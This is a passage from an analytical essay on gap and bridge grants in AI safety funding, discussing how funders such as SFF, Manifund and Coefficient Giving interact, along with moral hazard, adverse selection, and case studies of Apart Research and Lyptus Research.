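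Neel Nanda had a similar experience and thought it "extremely reasonable". After another funder gave Nanda a smaller grant, Open Philanthropy paid the difference between that grant and the amount it had approved. The money was salary for a fixed period of research, so a larger total would not have paid for more work. Nanda also pointed out that some projects do well with $100,000 but get worse with $200,000 because they try to grow too fast. But Nanda saw a risk that applicants would hide other funding, and that other grantmakers would avoid anything they expected Open Philanthropy to support.

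Oliver Habryka has used a compromise when evaluating grants for SFF and Lightspeed. If two funders with similar budgets disagree about how much an organisation should have, each pays half of its own preferred total. If one prefers $100,000 and the other $300,000, they pay $50,000 and $150,000, and the organisation gets $200,000. Neither funder can then save money by waiting for the other to pay in full.

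SFF evaluators also take other funders into account. One commenter on Manifund's post recalled reading, probably in one of Mowshowitz's accounts, that SFF evaluators give less when they expect Coefficient Giving to pay. Writing about the 2024 round, Mowshowitz described considering other funders more generally, putting less value on large grants to organisations that could make a strong case elsewhere and more on grants to those that other funders would find hard to assess. Mowshowitz thought METR, for example, was doing great work, but it was well known outside the usual circle of donors and its budget was quickly outgrowing SFF's. Mowshowitz still saw value in giving such groups small amounts as an endorsement, and tried to pay less attention than other evaluators did to who else had agreed or refused to fund a project, but could not ignore it entirely.

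Who loses from displacement also depends on who funded the gap grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lists both Tallinn and Moskovitz as sources for a grant in its 2026 round. Moskovitz also funds Coefficient Giving, so if his money reaches a project through SFF and Coefficient Giving then gives that project less, part of the saving goes back to him. Donors who fund a Manifund regrantor don't share in that saving.

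SFF has also tried rewarding outside money instead of subtracting it. In 2025 it introduced matching pledges, in which a funder promises to add to other people's donations at a set rate. At a one-to-one rate, a $50,000 outside donation would bring in another $50,000.

### Paying back whoever paid first

The commenter on Manifund's post who recalled SFF evaluators holding back also proposed that larger funders repay the fast funder. For example, if a project took $50,000 from a small funder and later received $500,000 from Coefficient Giving, $50,000 of that would go back to the small funder. SFF and Lightcone Commons already do something similar within their own rounds, but this proposal would apply between separate funders.

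The project would end up with $500,000, just as it would if Coefficient Giving subtracted the bridge and paid $450,000. But Coefficient Giving would bear the $50,000 cost instead of the small funder, which could use its money again.

Repayment would reverse the small funder's incentive by making the projects most likely to get a larger grant the cheapest to support in the meantime. At present, a regrantor who thinks a project has an 80% chance of a Coefficient Giving grant has good reason to leave it alone, since the money will probably come anyway. With repayment, a $50,000 bridge to that project would cost $10,000 on average, because the regrantor would lose the money one time in five. The same bridge to a project with a 10% chance would cost $45,000.

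The commenter thought the scheme worthwhile if small funders are faster and do more good per dollar than large ones. Coefficient Giving would also have to give up savings it can now make by subtracting other people's grants. Another commenter suggested that funders repay any donor who backed an excellent project early, without requiring them to join a shared programme, and the first commenter agreed. Zvi reported in 2024 that there had been little enthusiasm for rewarding past successes on the scale needed.

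Repayment would suit gap funding better than the rest of a regrantor's work, which includes finding projects that larger funders have missed. Those projects are the least likely to lead to a repayment, so a regrantor who wanted to keep a budget full would do better to predict what Coefficient Giving was about to fund.

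## Does gap funding create moral hazard or other harms?

Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else will bear part of the cost. If fast funders reliably cover gaps, larger grantmakers might take longer to decide, and grantees might save less. Fast funders might also check projects less thoroughly because they expect a larger funder to do it later. In AI safety, at least one donor has publicly asked about a grantee's lack of savings. The worries about slower decisions and weaker checks are inferences from incentives, and there is little data on any of the three.

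### When a rescue changes behaviour

In *The Soft Budget Constraint*, the economist János Kornai (1986) described firms that could spend more than they earned because another institution, typically the state, would pay the difference. The more likely a firm thinks a rescue is, the softer its budget constraint. In a later essay with the same title, Kornai (2014) added that the problem develops when people come to expect bailouts, and that single bailouts do not create it by themselves.

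James Buchanan's *The Samaritan's Dilemma* (2025), a reprint of a 1975 essay, helps explain why rescuers might pay even if they foresee this. Suppose a team can save $50,000 of its current grant or spend it on extra research, and a fast funder thinks keeping the team together is worth $100,000. If the team saves the money, it can cover its own gap. If it spends the money, the funder must either pay $50,000 or lose the team. Paying is the better choice for the funder, so a team that expects the funder to pay has little reason to save.

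A reputation for refusing would solve this, but the funder has to let a good team break up to earn one. In the example, that costs the funder $50,000 in lost value. The funder breaks even if the refusal leads one other team to save instead of asking for a bridge, and gains if two do. ProMarket, an economics publication, describes Buchanan's dilemma as partly one of "strategic courage". A later analysis, *Altruism and Strategic Courage*, finds that altruism alone does not explain the dilemma, because the Samaritan must also mind helping someone who gives nothing back. A funder who is happy to support teams without savings therefore does not face the dilemma, although it still bears the expense.

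Bridge grants are therefore most likely to change behaviour when teams expect them, can get them repeatedly, and would get them regardless of how they managed their money. Manifund's explicit bridge grants hardly meet these conditions, since they went to only two projects in a year. SFF's speculation grants are easier to anticipate, but they come with a full application and a later evaluation.

### Do grantees save too little?

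In mid-2025, Apart Research was about to run out of funding and asked for $954,800 to cover a year's work, mostly salaries for eight full-time staff. A donor who had given it about $300 the previous December responded with a post called *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*. The donor asked why Apart seemed to have no cash reserve and whether it had hired too quickly, but said this was not a criticism and did not suggest that Apart had been counting on a rescue.

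Apart Research accepted part of the point. It had planned its growth assuming its income would keep rising as it had from 2022 to 2024, and thought it might have done better to stay at its mid-2024 size for longer. It had also been confident that the LTFF would renew its support, because it had outperformed on its last grant, and had not realised that the LTFF was short of money. It blamed slow responses from funders for its appeal coming late. Apart Research (2025) reports raising about $680,000 in the previous 12 months, so the new budget was about 40% larger than its recent income.

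This looks more like overconfidence than moral hazard. Apart expected its usual funders to say yes, rather than expecting someone else to step in if they said no. It also bore much of the harm itself. By November 2025, it had about four full-time staff, half as many as the appeal had budgeted for. An organisation that could lose half its staff has a strong reason to save, if its funders give it enough money to do so.

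Lyptus Research fits Kornai's definition more closely, because it overspent and a bridge grant then covered back pay for its founder, Sean Peters. But Peters had used his personal savings without any promise of repayment. Joel Becker saw the opposite problem, writing that Peters was continuing a "streak of under-asking for funding". We can't tell from one group how common such rescues are. If back pay became routine, though, founders who overspent would take a smaller risk than Peters did.

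### Do larger grantmakers take longer?

A programme officer with a long queue may feel less urgency about an applicant whose gap funding covers the next two months. But if decisions are slow because there are too few evaluators, more urgency would mostly reorder the queue rather than increase the number of decisions. Applicants with no money might move ahead of those with gap funding. That could be sensible triage, although the applicants who wait longer might then need a second gap grant.

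Manifund's explicit bridge grants are also too small to put much pressure on Coefficient Giving or take much away. They totaled $168,000 over about a year, roughly 0.04% of the $400 million that Coefficient Giving is thought to have given to AI safety in 2025.

The argument is more plausible for SFF, which runs both the fast grants and the slow rounds. Of the $34.3 million that SFF recommended in 2025, about $6.2 million (18%) had already reached grantees as speculation grants. Early payments on that scale help applicants tolerate a six-to-eight-month round, and may make it easier for SFF to keep rounds that long. But advances don't have to make a funder complacent, since Lightcone Commons also offers them and hopes to move to monthly rounds.

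### Do fast funders check too little?

A person making an early grant may assume that a larger funder will catch any mistakes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) later evaluation discourages this because the result affects the future budget of the early grantmaker, or "speculator". SFF warns that a poor evaluation can also damage the reputations of the speculator and the grantee. Some speculators face less public damage because SFF lets them take part anonymously.

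SFF's 2025 results give a partial check on how well speculators chose. Seven organisations on its published list received speculation grants larger than the amount the round later recommended. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, for example, was awarded $235,000 early, but evaluators later recommended $85,000. These seven differences account for all of the $590,000 that SFF reports as excess, which is about 9% of the speculation money already paid to listed grantees. The figure therefore leaves out any applicant who received a speculation grant and then got no recommendation. Those grants would be the speculators' worst choices, so 9% probably understates how much the evaluators disagreed with them.

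Speculators also have a reason to approve some grants before they are convinced a project is good, because a speculation grant guarantees that the application will be considered. More than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. Seven of the grants on the 2025 list were for $10,000. A speculator might reasonably grant that much to get a project in front of evaluators and deliberately leave the detailed checking to them. The risk is greater when a speculator grants several hundred thousand dollars for the same reason.

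Manifund has no formula linking a regrantor's next budget to a larger funder's decision, so it relies more on the regrantor's care and on publicity. Both seem to have worked in the Lyptus case. Becker consulted colleagues, praised the group's human baselines and attention to detail, and publicly warned that the newest AI models would probably solve all the tasks in its study. Anyone considering a larger grant could read that criticism alongside the recommendation.

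### Adverse selection and the Apart appeal

Even a careful fast funder might see a worse set of projects than other funders do, because of adverse selection. If larger funders take the best applicants, those who turn to a fast funder will include many whom the larger funders have rejected.

For example, suppose half of 100 applicants deserve funding. A larger funder approves 80% of the deserving ones and 20% of the others. It rejects 50 applicants, of whom only 10 deserve funding. A fast funder that picked at random would therefore be right 20% of the time if it picked from the rejected applicants, but 50% of the time if it picked before the larger funder had decided. So a pending applicant is much more likely to deserve funding than a rejected one, though the difference is smaller if the larger funder approves the easy cases first and leaves the doubtful ones waiting.

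Neel Nanda considers adverse selection when choosing grants. Explaining a $60,000 grant to a blogging fellowship, Nanda wrote on Manifund that the funding system had overlooked the fellowship, so "there's not adverse selection in funding this". If larger funders never considered a project, its lack of funding is not evidence that they thought it was weak.

Apart's case is harder to interpret, because funders can also reject applications because they lack money. Apart says that its evaluator at the LTFF rated it second-highest among their grants, and that the LTFF turned it down because the request was too large for a fund short of cash. If so, the rejection is weak evidence about Apart's quality. Apart also thought that Open Philanthropy had engaged with its applications only to a limited extent, and that Apart itself had missed chances to answer the funder's doubts. The funders might give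 different explanations.

Most of the regrantors' $115,000 came from Richard Ngo, who thought hands-on experimentation was probably the best form of AI safety outreach and that Apart Research did it well. Another regrantor, Gavin Leech, noted that three comparable groups also struggled to get institutional funding. This could mean that larger funders undervalue such groups, or that they have assessed this kind of work and found it less useful than research or policy. Apart also told Austin Chen of Manifund that its chief executive, Esben Kran, had become chairman and was interim chief executive until the board found a replacement, while also building a for-profit sister organisation called Seldon.

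Smaller gifts brought the Manifund appeal to $135,000, about 14% of its goal and enough for roughly seven weeks of planned spending. Apart had said that $120,000 would let it keep its place in the field but would require cuts to staff and all its programmes.

There is little sign that a larger grant followed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) included $294,000 for Apart, but Apart is not on SFF's 2025 list, which covers most of that round's recommendations. In November 2025, Apart asked for donations again in a post that mentioned no new large grant for its general costs. The regrantors' money therefore seems to have helped Apart continue at a smaller size, rather than sustaining it until a larger grant arrived.

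That outcome doesn't show that the regrantors chose badly. Apart's five hackathons since June included one with more than 1,000 participants, held the weekend of its November post. The grant may have been good value if the regrantors meant to fund a smaller Apart, but it doesn't appear to have worked if they meant to give a larger funder time to say yes.

### Are short grants themselves harmful?

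In 2023, when the LTFF was short of money, a donor asked why it did not pay researchers in instalments. Many of the grants it was struggling to afford were 6-to-12-month stipends. The donor suggested paying half at first and deciding on the rest three months later, when larger donors might have arrived. An LTFF staff member's figures had implied that waiting for those donors could make 40% more money available, so the donor would rather fund 14 researchers in instalments than 10 of similar quality up front.

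Linchuan Zhang, an LTFF grantmaker, replied that even a 12-month grant was hard on an independent researcher. With three-month grants, Zhang expected many people to spend much of their time looking for jobs, and some to leave for universities or companies. Project leads would struggle to hire anyone, and funding a graduate student for part of a semester might not even be possible. The donor agreed that paying up front was better for each researcher, but still thought 14 was worth the disruption.

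The disagreement is partly about how much research time the instalments would take up. Fourteen researchers produce as much as ten uninterrupted ones if each loses 4/14, or about 29%, of their output, which is a little under four weeks of a three-month grant. If each spent one week on a renewal application, the donor would still get much more research by funding fourteen. If each spent a month job-hunting, there would be no gain, even before counting anyone who quits. Neither side had figures for how much time researchers lose.

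Zhang also doubted the 40% figure and objected that the later money was hypothetical. The LTFF could plan around $100,000 in hand, but not around $140,000 that a donor was only thinking of giving. Zhang asked such donors to make an explicit commitment, which the fund could probably borrow against. A commitment would also help researchers, because three months' pay with a firm promise of nine more is much less disruptive than three months' pay followed by another application.

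Becker complained about Lyptus that small rounds take up the funder's time as well as the applicant's. Becker said the field was in "extreme triage" and did not want to evaluate a series of small requests from the group. A bridge grant does less harm when the team has already submitted its larger application, because it can do research while it waits for a decision.

### Which safeguards would help?

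Several rules could limit these harms, and some funders already use versions of them:

| Safeguard | Main purpose | Current use |
|---|---|---|
| A larger application is already pending | Limits adverse selection | SFF uses one form for both requests; Lyptus got its Manifund grants before applying for larger ones |
| A cap in months | Prevents open-ended support | Lyptus and TransformerLens each chose two months |
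| No automatic second bridge | Stops teams from relying on rescues | SFF speculators decide case by case; Becker stopped when the budget ran out |
| Deduction from the later award | Prevents double payment | SFF and Lightcone Commons |
| A wind-down payment after a refusal | Reduces job-hunting during the wait | Not part of SFF's published rules |

Requiring a pending application is probably the most useful of these, but a strict requirement would have excluded Lyptus. A funder could instead set a date by which the team must apply. A cap should depend on when the larger funder expects to decide, since two months of funding would run out before an SFF round ended. Becker's experience also suggests that a cap can be too tight if a good team has to ask for more money before it has had time to do anything.

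Refusing a team a second bridge grant would be unfair if the larger funder is running late. It makes more sense if the team missed its own application date, because the team could have avoided that. SFF's deduction doesn't settle whether a team should get a second bridge grant. If an early grant exceeds the round's recommendation, SFF does not carry the difference into the next round, so the grantee can ask again without owing anything.

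With a wind-down payment, the fast funder would promise the researcher, say, one extra month's pay if the larger funder says no. The researcher could then keep working until the decision and look for a job afterwards. The promise would cost the fast funder nothing if the larger grant came through. If it didn't, the fast funder would find it easier to refuse another bridge grant, because the researcher's pay wouldn't stop the same day.
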